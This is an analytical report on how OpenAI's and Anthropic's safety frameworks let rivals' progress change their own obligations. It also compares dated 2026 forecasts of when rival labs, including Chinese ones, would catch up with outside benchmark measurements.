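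Evidence of copying also doesn't show how close a rival is. Moonshot's Kimi K3 would get the same score on a test whether its abilities came from Claude or from Moonshot's own research, but knowing the source would help predict what Moonshot does next. A company that depends on copying will struggle to overtake the lab it copies, and may fall back if that lab cuts off its access. In an April 2026 memo reported by ASIS International, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued that distilled models might only appear to match American ones on "select benchmarks". Outsiders can test that by giving the models new questions, though a poor result would not prove distillation.

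## Safety rules that depend on what rivals are doing

A lab that thinks a rival has caught up, whether through copying or independent research, may want to relax its own safety rules. OpenAI and Anthropic have each allowed for this in their safety frameworks with a rival-dependent clause, meaning a provision whose effect depends on what other developers have done or will soon do. In the cases discussed so far, a lab made a claim about a rival, and outsiders could at least ask for the evidence. Under these clauses, a lab's private beliefs about its rivals can change what its own rules require, and Anthropic can even be freed from a duty without saying anything about a rival.

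### OpenAI's clause on less careful rivals

Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement. A model has "High" capability if it significantly increases an existing danger, for example by helping a novice make a known biological weapon. OpenAI promised not to release such a model until safeguards had sufficiently reduced the risk. A model has "Critical" capability if it creates a new kind of danger. Such a model needs safeguards even during development. OpenAI had not yet worked out those safeguards, and it promised to halt development of any Critical model until it had.

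A short section headed "Marginal risk" makes an exception. Another developer might develop or release a High or Critical system without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may adjust the safeguards it requires in the same area, on three conditions:

- It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
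- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to back this up.

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI, which had earlier ruled out releasing any model above "medium risk", would now consider releasing one with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar model. The clause does allow this if its conditions are met. But OpenAI had not specified any safeguards for Critical models, so nobody could say what relaxed safeguards would look like.

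The words "develop or release" make the exception wider than Fortune's summary suggests, because they cover models that a rival has developed but not released, which outsiders can't test. OpenAI must confirm something that has already happened, so a forecast that a rival will soon release a dangerous model isn't enough. But it hasn't promised to publish that confirmation. It promises to share information about whether its own safeguards are stronger than the rival's. It could hardly show that without describing the rival's safeguards, but it doesn't say who would receive the information or how detailed it would be.

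An open-weight model would probably meet the test most easily. As CAISI has warned, anyone who hosts such a model can get around its safeguards. The developer of an open-weight model with High capability can therefore hardly have protections comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI would then have to judge whether weakening the safeguards on its own model would add much risk. It might add little if attackers could do the same harm with the open-weight model, but much more if OpenAI's model were more capable or easier to use.

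OpenAI says it included the last condition to avoid a race to the bottom on safety. Suppose its safeguards scored 90 and a rival's scored 40. OpenAI could go down to 41. Other labs with the same condition could do the same, but none could go below the rival. If the rival then slipped to 20, they could all drop to 21. So the condition keeps labs from undercutting one another, but the least careful developer can still lower the minimum for the rest.

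Rivals also affect OpenAI's decisions in a less noticed way. Before a release, an internal committee called the Safety Advisory Group decides whether the planned safeguards are sufficient. Among other things, it considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds, including any public evidence of their safeguards. The committee doesn't have to confirm any of this rigorously, and OpenAI doesn't have to announce that a rival's model affected the decision. OpenAI does promise to publish its reasons for major releases, though it may summarise or redact them. A rival's release could therefore make weaker safeguards look sufficient without OpenAI using its marginal-risk clause.

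### Anthropic's three scenarios

Anthropic's earlier rule was stricter. In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risks below acceptable levels. But it added in a footnote that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent measures.

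In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* as version 3.0. Version 3.4 followed in July and was still in force when Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on 2 December. The policy (Anthropic, 2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of other companies from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Appendix A describes three scenarios in which Anthropic's knowledge of its competitors gives it further duties.

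| Scenario | What Anthropic needs evidence of | Standard | What it must then do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | No competitor will soon develop a "highly capable" model, when Anthropic has one or is about to | "Clear evidence" | Delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors have strong safety measures | Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make that argument | "Strong evidence" | Match or exceed their overall safety, delaying if needed |
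| General upleveling | A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | "Strong evidence" | Make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily delay |

A "highly capable" model is one that crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold is also met if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal rate that is plausibly due in large part to automation and likely to accelerate further.

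If Anthropic were in the lead, it would have to meet something close to its own recommendations for the industry. For automated research, these recommendations include security that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to defeat, and controls that would stop the company's own chief executive from misusing a model. When that requirement doesn't apply, Anthropic plans to run ambitious security projects, log its AI development and check the logs for threats, test its models' behaviour and safeguards, and publish what it finds. These measures are substantial, but Anthropic says it can't guarantee that they would make such advanced AI safe.

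Anthropic leaves several of the most important words undefined. It doesn't say how many months "soon" covers, how large a "significant lead" must be, or whether "clear" evidence is better than "strong" evidence. By CAISI's measure, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 was about six months behind the American frontier. If a Chinese lab were equally far behind in automating research, and no other competitor were closer, Anthropic would have a duty to delay unless six months counted as "soon".

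A leader's duty to delay is also harder to trigger than to end. Anthropic has to delay only if it has clear evidence that no competitor is close, but it can stop once it no longer believes its lead is significant. A rumour about a competitor might be enough to change that belief, even if it would not count as clear evidence.

The scenarios also leave a gap. Suppose four competitors will soon have highly capable models, and three are very careful but the fourth is careless. Anthropic isn't clearly in the lead and can't show that every competitor is safe, so neither duty to delay applies. It would still have to try to copy any practical safeguard the careful competitors had, but it wouldn't have to hold back a model while it did so.

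### What happens when a lab doesn't know

Doubt about rivals keeps OpenAI's ordinary requirements in place, because its marginal-risk clause applies only when it can confirm what a rival has done. The same doubt leaves Anthropic free to go ahead, since it has no duty to delay as the leader if it can't tell how close its competitors are.

This doesn't make OpenAI's framework safer overall, because the two clauses have different effects. OpenAI's clause lets it lower safeguards it would otherwise require. Anthropic's scenarios add duties to the measures it has promised to take whatever rivals do, such as keeping its present protections against biological misuse. But Anthropic has put the burden of proof on those who argue for delaying a dangerous model.

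That burden is hard to meet because the evidence has to cover every competitor. Suppose "clear evidence" means being 90% sure. If four competitors might soon have a highly capable model, and their chances are independent, Anthropic can be 90% sure that none will only if it puts each one's chance below about 2.6%. If it puts each at 5%, it is only 81% sure and has no duty to delay. Under the opposite rule, Anthropic would have to delay unless it had clear evidence that a competitor was close, so at 81% it would have to delay. The two rules give different results whenever Anthropic is between 10% and 90% sure that no competitor is close. Labs know little about one another's internal models, so Anthropic is probably in that range most of the time.

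A 90% standard would make sense for the decision itself only if being overtaken were nine times as bad as pressing ahead when nobody was close. Some people at Anthropic may believe that, but the company doesn't argue for any such ratio in the policy. It could reasonably reply that Appendix A only describes when it must delay. Anthropic (2026) explained in an April update that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, and the appendix has since included a statement that the company "would strongly consider" pausing even outside the three scenarios. A company might sensibly promise to stop only in clear cases and use its judgement in the rest, but outsiders can't tell whether it has broken a promise to consider something.

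Anthropic admits in the appendix that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies, and says it will then use its "best judgment". It could delay on weaker evidence than the table requires, or go ahead. The policy doesn't require Anthropic to publish its view of whether it is in the lead, or to announce when its managers decide that the evidence isn't clear. OpenAI, by contrast, would have to acknowledge publicly that it had lowered its requirements.

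Labs' own secrecy makes clear evidence scarce. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This may well be true, and it is a good reason for caution, but it would make it hard for a competitor with a safety policy like Anthropic's to get clear evidence about Anthropic. If every lab hid its progress for the same reason, the leader would rarely know it was ahead, and no lab would have a duty to wait.

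### The case for making promises conditional

Anthropic had a serious reason for abandoning its earlier promise. The danger from AI depends on what all developers do, so one developer can't make the world safe by promising to keep its own models safe. If a careful lab stops while others continue, people will get dangerous AI only a little later, and from developers with weaker protections. The careful lab will also have less influence, because some kinds of safety research require access to the most advanced models, and governments and other companies may listen less to a lab that has fallen behind. Anthropic concludes that pausing alone could leave the world less safe. It says this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for.

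To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the other developers together create a 5% risk of catastrophe, and a careful lab adds 1% by taking part. If the careful lab's research and example cut the others' risk to 3%, the total is 4%, and the lab does more good by staying. If they cut it only to 4.5%, the total is 5.5%, and the lab should stop. The argument for staying therefore depends on how much the careful lab reduces the risk from its rivals, minus any risk it adds by making them hurry.

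*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) offers evidence for that influence. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices drew them to it. Once a few have done so, he says, the other companies almost always become much more interested in that practice. This is plausible, but outsiders can't check this claim about rivals either, and a company may become interested in a safeguard without adopting it. Amodei also concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field, which has to be weighed against that influence.

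The argument is harder to accept when several labs use it at once, since each can see itself as the careful one. All of them might prefer that everyone pause, yet none would pause alone. Conditional promises are a standard remedy. If each lab promises to be as careful as the others, and can see what they are doing, all of them can become more careful without any falling behind. Anthropic has made such a promise, to match competitors that have strong safety measures. It says these commitments can help if developers invest in "legible demonstrations" that they put safety first. But if the labs can't see one another's safeguards, each can keep waiting for evidence that the others will never provide.

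The collective-action argument also supports less than Anthropic's clause allows. It gives a lab a reason to continue when a careless competitor is close. When the lab doesn't know how close its competitors are, the right choice depends on how likely a careless one is to be close and how bad it would be to stop or continue wrongly, neither of which the argument establishes.

Google DeepMind said in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework that whether it adopted the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. This is even more open-ended than Anthropic's appendix. In Meta's Frontier AI Framework of the same month, the test was whether a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic attack, so a model that only matched one already available elsewhere might not count. OpenAI compares a model's help with biological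 weapons against the tools people had in 2021, so a rival's new model can't make OpenAI's own model look less dangerous by that measure, though it can affect the safeguards OpenAI requires.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, gives a mixed verdict on Anthropic's change. GovAI thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow, and it values the new reports Anthropic promised to publish on its models' risks. But it notes that these reports still rely largely on what Anthropic chooses to disclose, and it fears that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. If they do, Anthropic will have fewer careful competitors to match.

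### Whether either lab has used its clause

OpenAI is not known to have lowered its requirements under the marginal-risk clause. The lack of an announcement is fairly good evidence that it hasn't, because the company promised to acknowledge any such change publicly. The framework was also still in place in May, when OpenAI (2026) described it as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The lack of an announcement is much weaker evidence about the Safety Advisory Group's weighing of baseline risk, which OpenAI never promised to announce.

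Anthropic came closer to triggering its own clause in November 2026. On 10 November, in an amendment to the filing for its planned share sale, the company said it had met its threshold for automated research. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the filing as basing this on what Anthropic expected "from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had seen from current models. A day earlier, in its report on the newly released Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had said it did not think that model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Both statements can be true, because the filing was about where the company's research was heading rather than about a single model.

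The filing matters for Appendix A because Anthropic's duty as leader can begin when it "will imminently develop" a highly capable model. If the future models Anthropic had in mind are close, the first half of the test is met, and the duty depends only on whether the company has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. Anthropic said in the filing that it was still evaluating the implications of meeting the threshold. It is not known to have said publicly whether it considers itself in the lead.

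On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Amodei's essay that month, which argues for slowing AI development, describes the company's steps as voluntary and unilateral. That fits Anthropic's general freedom to pause better than a duty under the appendix, although the appendix might have required something similar. The pause is also narrower than what a leader might owe under the appendix, since that duty covers development as well as deployment. Outsiders can still learn a little from the pause, because a lab that expected a competitor to overtake it within weeks would have been less likely to hold back its best products.

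Anthropic can also change the threshold itself, and has revised the wording twice since February, in April and in July. The July revision excluded cases where AI was greatly speeding up research but other things were slowing it down, so that overall progress was steady or falling. Anthropic excluded them because the threshold was meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement. That is a sensible reason, but the change narrowed the rule. It took effect on 8 July, and METR later thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July.

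In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expects that if a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, the lab will change the threshold or find some other way to ignore it. He also expects a lab to treat a plainly risky model as over the threshold even when the rules don't strictly say so. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have so far made what seem like good release decisions. But he objects that labs were originally meant to agree in advance on what they would do if certain things happened, and he thinks they should make some real sacrifices to honour such agreements. November's events partly support his view, in a way that favours Anthropic, because the company announced that it had met the threshold when it could probably have waited for more data.

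### What the Risk Reports show about competitors

Anthropic's policy does require it to write about its competitors in one situation. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report explaining how dangerous its models are and whether their benefits justify the risk. Anthropic may find that AI systems like its own create a high level of risk across the industry, and justify continuing partly because rivals would create much of that risk anyway. If so, it must say what it knows about how its models and safeguards compare with its rivals', and how the comparison affected its decision. If the comparison plays a major role, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must explicitly approve the report. This puts the burden of proof on going ahead, the reverse of Appendix A.

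Anthropic doesn't seem to have needed this provision yet. In its *Risk Report* (February 2026), it rated the risk from automated research very low, and the risks from sabotage by AI models and from known kinds of biological and chemical weapons very low but not negligible. It rated the risk from new kinds of weapon low, with substantial uncertainty. Because it had no high risk to justify, Anthropic did not have to analyse its competitors, and none of the report's section headings mentions a comparison with them.

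The February report promises two estimates for each danger. The "marginal" risk is what Anthropic's systems add to the risk from other developers' systems. The "absolute" risk is what the whole industry would create if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. Estimating absolute risk requires no information about rivals, because it assumes they are all like Anthropic. The estimate shows how dangerous Anthropic thinks its own practices would be if everyone followed them, but not how dangerous the real industry is, since other companies may be less careful. Estimating marginal risk does require a view of rivals, and readers need to know what that view is based on before they can rely on the result.

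Outside reviewers have looked mainly at Anthropic's own progress. In May, METR (2026) published a review of the February report's section on automated research. It concluded that the report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk and that the argument had significant problems with rigour. The report's low ratings meant that Anthropic did not have to discuss its competitors.

METR was more favourable about the same section of the August report. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, and said that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its research threshold by then. Anthropic had said in the public report that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration of less than a factor of two. According to Zinner, METR calculated from figures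 in the private version that the factor was 1.97, though most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not yet crossed the threshold.

An example in the policy shows how small that difference is. If progress normally amounts to a ninefold gain in a year, doubling the rate means an 81-fold gain (nine times nine). At 1.97 times the normal rate, the gain is about 76-fold. No measurement of AI research is precise enough to separate the two reliably, yet only one of them would trigger Anthropic's duties as a possible leader. METR could narrow the dispute only because it had seen private data. Readers of the public report would have known that the factor was below two, but not how close to two it was.

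These reviews covered the half of the leader's test that concerns Anthropic's own models. They did not cover the other half, whether a competitor will soon have something similar. Reviewers with access to Anthropic's evidence about competitors could examine it, and it may be easier to review than forecasts of Anthropic's own progress, since some of it would be public test results. They would still depend on what Anthropic had managed to find out about companies that hide their best models.

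Anthropic must get a full external review if a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and leaves out so much that readers can't judge its conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also ask for a review at any time, though Mowshowitz noted that it had not done so for the August report. In a full review, at least one outside reviewer sees each section with almost nothing removed and comments publicly on the reasoning and the redactions.

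The next report is due by February 2027. If it covers a model that has crossed the research threshold, and Anthropic argues that it must continue because competitors are close, the company will have to say what it knows about them. The public version may leave out the details, but if the redactions are significant, at least one outside reviewer will have read the redacted material. If Anthropic finds that the overall risk is still low, it won't have to say anything about its competitors.

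## Forecasts of when rivals will catch up, set against outside measurements

Anthropic's duty to hold back a model when it is in the lead depends partly on whether it expects a competitor to have something similar soon. People inside and outside the labs have made several such forecasts with specific dates, and enough time has passed to check some of them. Outsiders have also become much better at measuring how far apart the labs are, although their 2026 estimates of the gap for a single Chinese model ranged from six weeks to more than seven months.

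### What Anthropic expected of its rivals

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. It gave about 50 organisations access so they could fix their software first, and withheld the model from everyone else. In its launch statement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company warned that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate", but gave no date.

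Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, gave a more specific forecast. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reports that he expected other companies to release models with similar powers in "as soon as six months or as far out as 18". The wording is the reporter's, not Graham's. Counting from the announcement, that means between October 2026 and October 2027.

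Anthropic narrowed the forecast on 2 June in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). It expected "many other AI companies" to have models in the same class within 6 to 12 months, and warned that they could release them without safeguards against misuse. This forecast would come true only if many companies succeeded, while Graham's could come true with two. But the companies could fulfill it without releasing their models, and outsiders can't count models that companies keep private.

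Anthropic used these forecasts to justify restricting Mythos Preview and to urge defenders to hurry. The only evidence it offered was the general pace of AI progress, which anyone could see. Axios reported in the same article that OpenAI was already finishing a similar model, which it planned to give to a small set of companies. If so, a rival was weeks away rather than six months. That would strengthen the case for hurrying but weaken the case for withholding the model, since withholding it would give defenders less time than Graham's forecast implied.

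Someone outside the labs made a similar forecast that week. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Platformer (*Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*) that open-weight models would catch up in bug finding in "something like six months". Stamos works for a security company, which may gain customers if people fear attacks.

### Musk, Tang and a Chinese Fable 5

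Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its next flagship, to the public on 9 June. Ten days later, Morales (2026) reported in *CEO of Chinese Anthropic rival tells Elon Musk* that Musk expected China to have a model of the same class, probably in the first quarter of 2027. Jie Tang, the head of Z.ai, replied that it "won't take that long", which Morales took to mean before the end of 2026.

Musk's forecast allowed Chinese companies roughly seven to ten months from Fable 5's release to match it, and Tang's allowed less than seven. Neither is known to have said what would make a model "Fable 5-class". Both also had something to gain. Musk's AI business competes with Anthropic, and a forecast that others will soon match Fable 5 makes Anthropic look less special. Tang's company, Z.ai, had listed its shares in Hong Kong in January and was planning a second listing in Shanghai to raise more money.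 According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the company's market value rose from $7 billion to about $65 billion in its first six months on the stock market.

Z.ai had also just overrated itself. It released GLM-5.2 three days before Morales's report and described its coding ability as roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7, then two months old, and Claude Opus 4.8, then three weeks old. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own unpublished programming test and found the model significantly weaker than Claude Opus 4.6, which was more than four months old. Z.ai may have reported its results honestly, since they came from standard coding tests. But an investor who relied on its description would have thought Z.ai was at least two months closer to Anthropic than CAISI's test suggested.

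### How outsiders measure the gap

No single test covers everything an AI model can do, so organizations that measure AI progress combine many. Epoch AI does this with item response theory, a method exam designers use to compare students who took different exams. It gives each model a capability *c*, and each test a difficulty *d* and a slope *s* for how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. The predicted score is 1 / (1 + e^(−s(c − d))), so a model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch then finds the values that best fit all the available scores. A model doesn't have to take every test, and an easy test that every good model passes hardly affects the ranking at the top.

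On this index, Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by seven months on average from 2023 to the end of 2025. The gap stayed between four and 14 months.

CAISI uses a related method, on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten, so a model with an even chance at a task would succeed about 91% of the time with 400 more points. CAISI runs Chinese open-weight models on its own servers, and it repeated two of Z.ai's published results to check that it had set up GLM-5.2 correctly. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in May, compared with about six months for GLM-5.2 in July.

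The company Artificial Analysis uses a simpler method, publishing a weighted average of scores on tests it chooses, with weights it also sets. Its ranking appears quickly and favours commercially useful work, but it depends on those weights and measures gaps in points rather than months.

### A lag worked out with real dates

OpenAI released its reasoning model o3 on 16 April 2025. When Epoch published its comparison of American and Chinese models at the end of that year, no Chinese model had matched o3. The lag was already more than eight months, but its final length was unknown. Statisticians call such a figure censored, because the observation stopped before the event happened. Averaging only the lags that have ended leaves out the slowest cases and makes the follower look faster than it is.

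In the scores Epoch AI published in May 2026, o3 has 147.3. The first Chinese model to score higher was Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, with 148.2. It came out on 27 January 2026, 286 days (9.4 months) after o3. Other reasonable ways of measuring the lag from the same scores give different answers.

| How to count | From | To | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Chinese model to score above o3 | o3's release, 16 April 2025 | Kimi K2.5, 27 January 2026 | 9.4 months |
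| Treat a score within one point as a match | o3's release, 16 April 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2, 1 December 2025 | 7.5 months |
| Start when OpenAI announced o3 | 20 December 2024 | Kimi K2.5, 27 January 2026 | 13.2 months |
| Start when American models moved clearly past Kimi K2.5's level | GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | Kimi K2.5, 27 January 2026 | 5.7 months |

Epoch treats scores within one point as equal. In its December data, DeepSeek-V3.2 was more than two points below o3, so it didn't count as a match. Epoch later re-estimated the scores with more test results, and the difference shrank to 0.8 points. By Epoch's rule, then, a Chinese model had matched o3 in December. Each score is also uncertain by several points, far more than the one-point difference between o3 and Kimi K2.5. A precise number of months therefore overstates how well anyone can date such a match.

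Most published estimates are the same kind of figure as the 5.7 months in the bottom row. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, calls this the backward-looking gap. A forecast like Graham's is about the forward-looking gap, which is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level.

A rival's lag can be measured by how long ago the leader had the rival's current score, or by how long the rival will take to reach the leader's current score. The two can differ a lot if the leader is improving faster. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the leader scores 160 and gains two points a month, while the rival scores 152 and gains one. The leader passed 152 four months ago, but the rival will need eight months to reach 160. A lab could accurately describe this rival as either four months behind or eight months away.

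### Kimi K3 and the lead that vanished for a summer

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. On Moonshot's own list of 35 tests, the model beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 and Fable 5 on 12. It also beat Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at building web pages in a comparison by the evaluator Arena, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, wrote that the US lead had "seemingly shrunk from months to weeks". The article discloses that Chow's newspaper, the South China Morning Post, belongs to Alibaba, whose new model was part of the story. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, published a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

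"Weeks" was a fair description of some results. Scaling01 collected or calculated several estimates in the days after the announcement:

| Measure of Kimi K3 | Gap |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, looking back | About 1.5 months |
| Provisional score on Epoch's index, looking back | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Trend lines fitted to Epoch's index, looking back | About 6 months |
| FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test | More than 7 months, since it scored below GPT-5.2 Pro |

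Much of the spread comes from what the tests cover. Programming and agent tasks, in which a model works through many steps with software tools, made up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, and Kimi K3 was strongest in those areas. Moonshot's list was similarly weighted, with two thirds of its tests involving images or agent tasks and none covering hacking or biology. Government testers at UK AISI and CAISI did test hacking, asking Kimi K3 to attack 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. It never ran code of its choice, the most serious outcome, while the strongest models did so on 20 of the 41 on average. Yet Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, so a rival can be months behind and still have a dangerous ability.

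CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 hint that training to familiar tests may matter too. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of expert science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91%, level with Opus 4.8. On CAISI's unpublished programming test, it scored 42%, against 61% for Opus 4.8 and 80% for Mythos Preview. The difference doesn't prove that Z.ai trained on the public questions. The two tests measure different skills, and nearly every strong model now scores above 90% on GPQA Diamond, so it can't distinguish the best models from other strong ones. Distillation might also raise a model's scores more in some areas than others. Scores also depend on the wording of the instructions. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5 to 10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai supplied.

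All these comparisons use released models. Anthropic's staff had been able to use Mythos Preview since 24 February, six weeks before it was announced, and most customers still couldn't use it when Kimi K3 appeared. Scaling01 estimated Mythos Preview's score on Epoch's index at 161, compared with about 155.5 for Kimi K3. Including Mythos Preview would have changed the forward-looking gap a great deal, but not the backward-looking gap, which depends only on when American models passed Kimi K3's level. Scaling01 expected Chinese models to reach 161 in March 2027, 11 months after Mythos Preview was announced, with a range from late December to mid-June.

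Scaling01 concluded that China had not caught up, and Chinese models soon fell in the rankings. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), an Associated Press report, noted that Kimi K3 was third on the Artificial Analysis index in July but ninth by mid-September, overtaken by newer models. By 8 December no Chinese model was in the top ten, according to Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026). The best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, had 47 points and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had 65, a gap of 18 points, up from four in January.

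The gap's increase from four points to 18 overstates how far the Chinese labs fell behind, because Artificial Analysis changed its index in the meantime. The new version gives 60% of the weight to questions that aren't public and 55% to complex agent tasks, and Chinese models do worse on both. But Huxiu also reports that in little more than a month, the best American score rose by seven points and the best Chinese score by one, which widened the gap from 12 points to 18. That six-point increase probably reflects new models rather than new questions.

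In October, Epoch found that the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind the best closed ones in cybersecurity (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). That is slightly longer than the British institute's July figure of four to seven months, but the two groups use different tests, so the lag may not have grown.

### What chips suggest about the next year

Test scores describe existing models, so outsiders also estimate a rival's computing power to judge what it can build next. Computing power is hard to hide because data centres are large and use a lot of electricity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* covers a site in Inner Mongolia. Epoch identifies the cooling equipment in satellite pictures and works out how much heat it can remove, which indicates how much power the chips can draw. It combines this with company statements and what it knows about the supply and efficiency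 of Huawei's chips. In November it put the site at 170 megawatts, enough for computing power equal to about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. It expects the equivalent of 141,000 by early 2028.

The United States and China are much further apart in computing power than in test scores. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 had gone to the United States and about 10% to China. These figures count chips by location, so China's share excludes any computers that Chinese companies rent abroad.

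Epoch AI projects that China's own chip industry won't close that gap soon. AI chips need a special kind of fast memory, and Epoch expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much of it as Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, it expects Nvidia's advantage in computing power per unit of memory to grow from nearly threefold to ninefold. Together, these figures imply that Nvidia's output of computing power will be roughly 200 times Huawei's in 2026 and 100 times in 2028. Epoch estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as China could supply, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output.

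These numbers suggest that China is unlikely to pull ahead through scale before 2028, but they are weaker evidence about whether it can stay six months behind. Following takes less computing power than leading because the leader has already shown which ideas work, and the computing power needed to reach a given level falls every year. DeepSeek matched o1 in January 2025 with far fewer chips than OpenAI had, which a forecast based on chips alone would probably have missed.

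### How the forecasts have done

To score a forecast fairly, someone has to specify the rivals, the test, how close a score must be to count as a match, and the deadline before looking at the results. If the forecaster gave a probability, the usual measure is the squared difference between that probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Labs rarely give probabilities, so outsiders mostly have to work with windows such as "6 to 18 months".

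A wide window is easier to hit, so a good scoring rule must penalise width. One standard rule adds the window's width to a penalty for missing it, and lower scores are better. For a window that should be right 80% of the time, the penalty is ten times the size of the miss. Graham didn't say how confident he was, but suppose he was 80% confident in his 12-month window. If the first match came after eight months, he would score 12. If it came after half a month, he would miss by five and a half months and score 67. Someone who had said "within a year" would score 12 in both cases.

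A rival may have caught up within about half a month, because OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. According to *How good is Mythos?*, GPT-5.5 scored 81.8% on CyberGym, a test of hacking ability, and Mythos Preview scored 83.1%. GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher on CAISI's set of hacking puzzles, with 70.5% against 65.6%. But Mythos Preview was well ahead on a test of building a working attack from a known flaw, with 57% against 41%. Anthropic had been especially worried about that skill, so Graham could fairly answer that GPT-5.5 wasn't a full match. Epoch AI put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of trend across some fifteen cybersecurity tests, which fits a forecast of six months or more for a rival improving at the usual pace.

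Even the earliest date in Graham's forecast still looks too late. American labs had been overtaking one another within weeks. On Epoch's scores, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 edged past Google's Gemini 3 Pro after 23 days in late 2025, and both OpenAI and Google passed Anthropic's best public model early in 2026. An outsider who knew only this history would have expected at least one rival to get close to Mythos Preview well before October. Anthropic underestimated how close its rivals were in an announcement that made its own lead look large, though nothing suggests the underestimate was deliberate.

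The table shows where each forecast stood in early December 2026.

| Forecast | Window or deadline | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Graham: other companies release similar models | October 2026 to October 2027 | Probably too slow. OpenAI came close in April, except at building attacks |
| Anthropic: many companies have such models | December 2026 to June 2027 | Too early to score |
| Stamos: open-weight models catch up in bug finding | About October 2026 | Close if he meant April's closed models, wrong if he meant October's |
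| Tang: a Chinese Fable 5-class model | End of 2026 | Came true for web pages in July, not shown for overall ability |
| Musk: the same | January to March 2027 | Too early to score |

By late October, OpenAI and Google had both released models that scored at least 166 on Epoch's index, above the estimate for Mythos Preview. These models count towards Anthropic's June forecast if "Mythos-class" means equal in overall ability, though the index doesn't show whether they were as good at hacking. Two companies are not "many", and Anthropic would need to say how many it meant.

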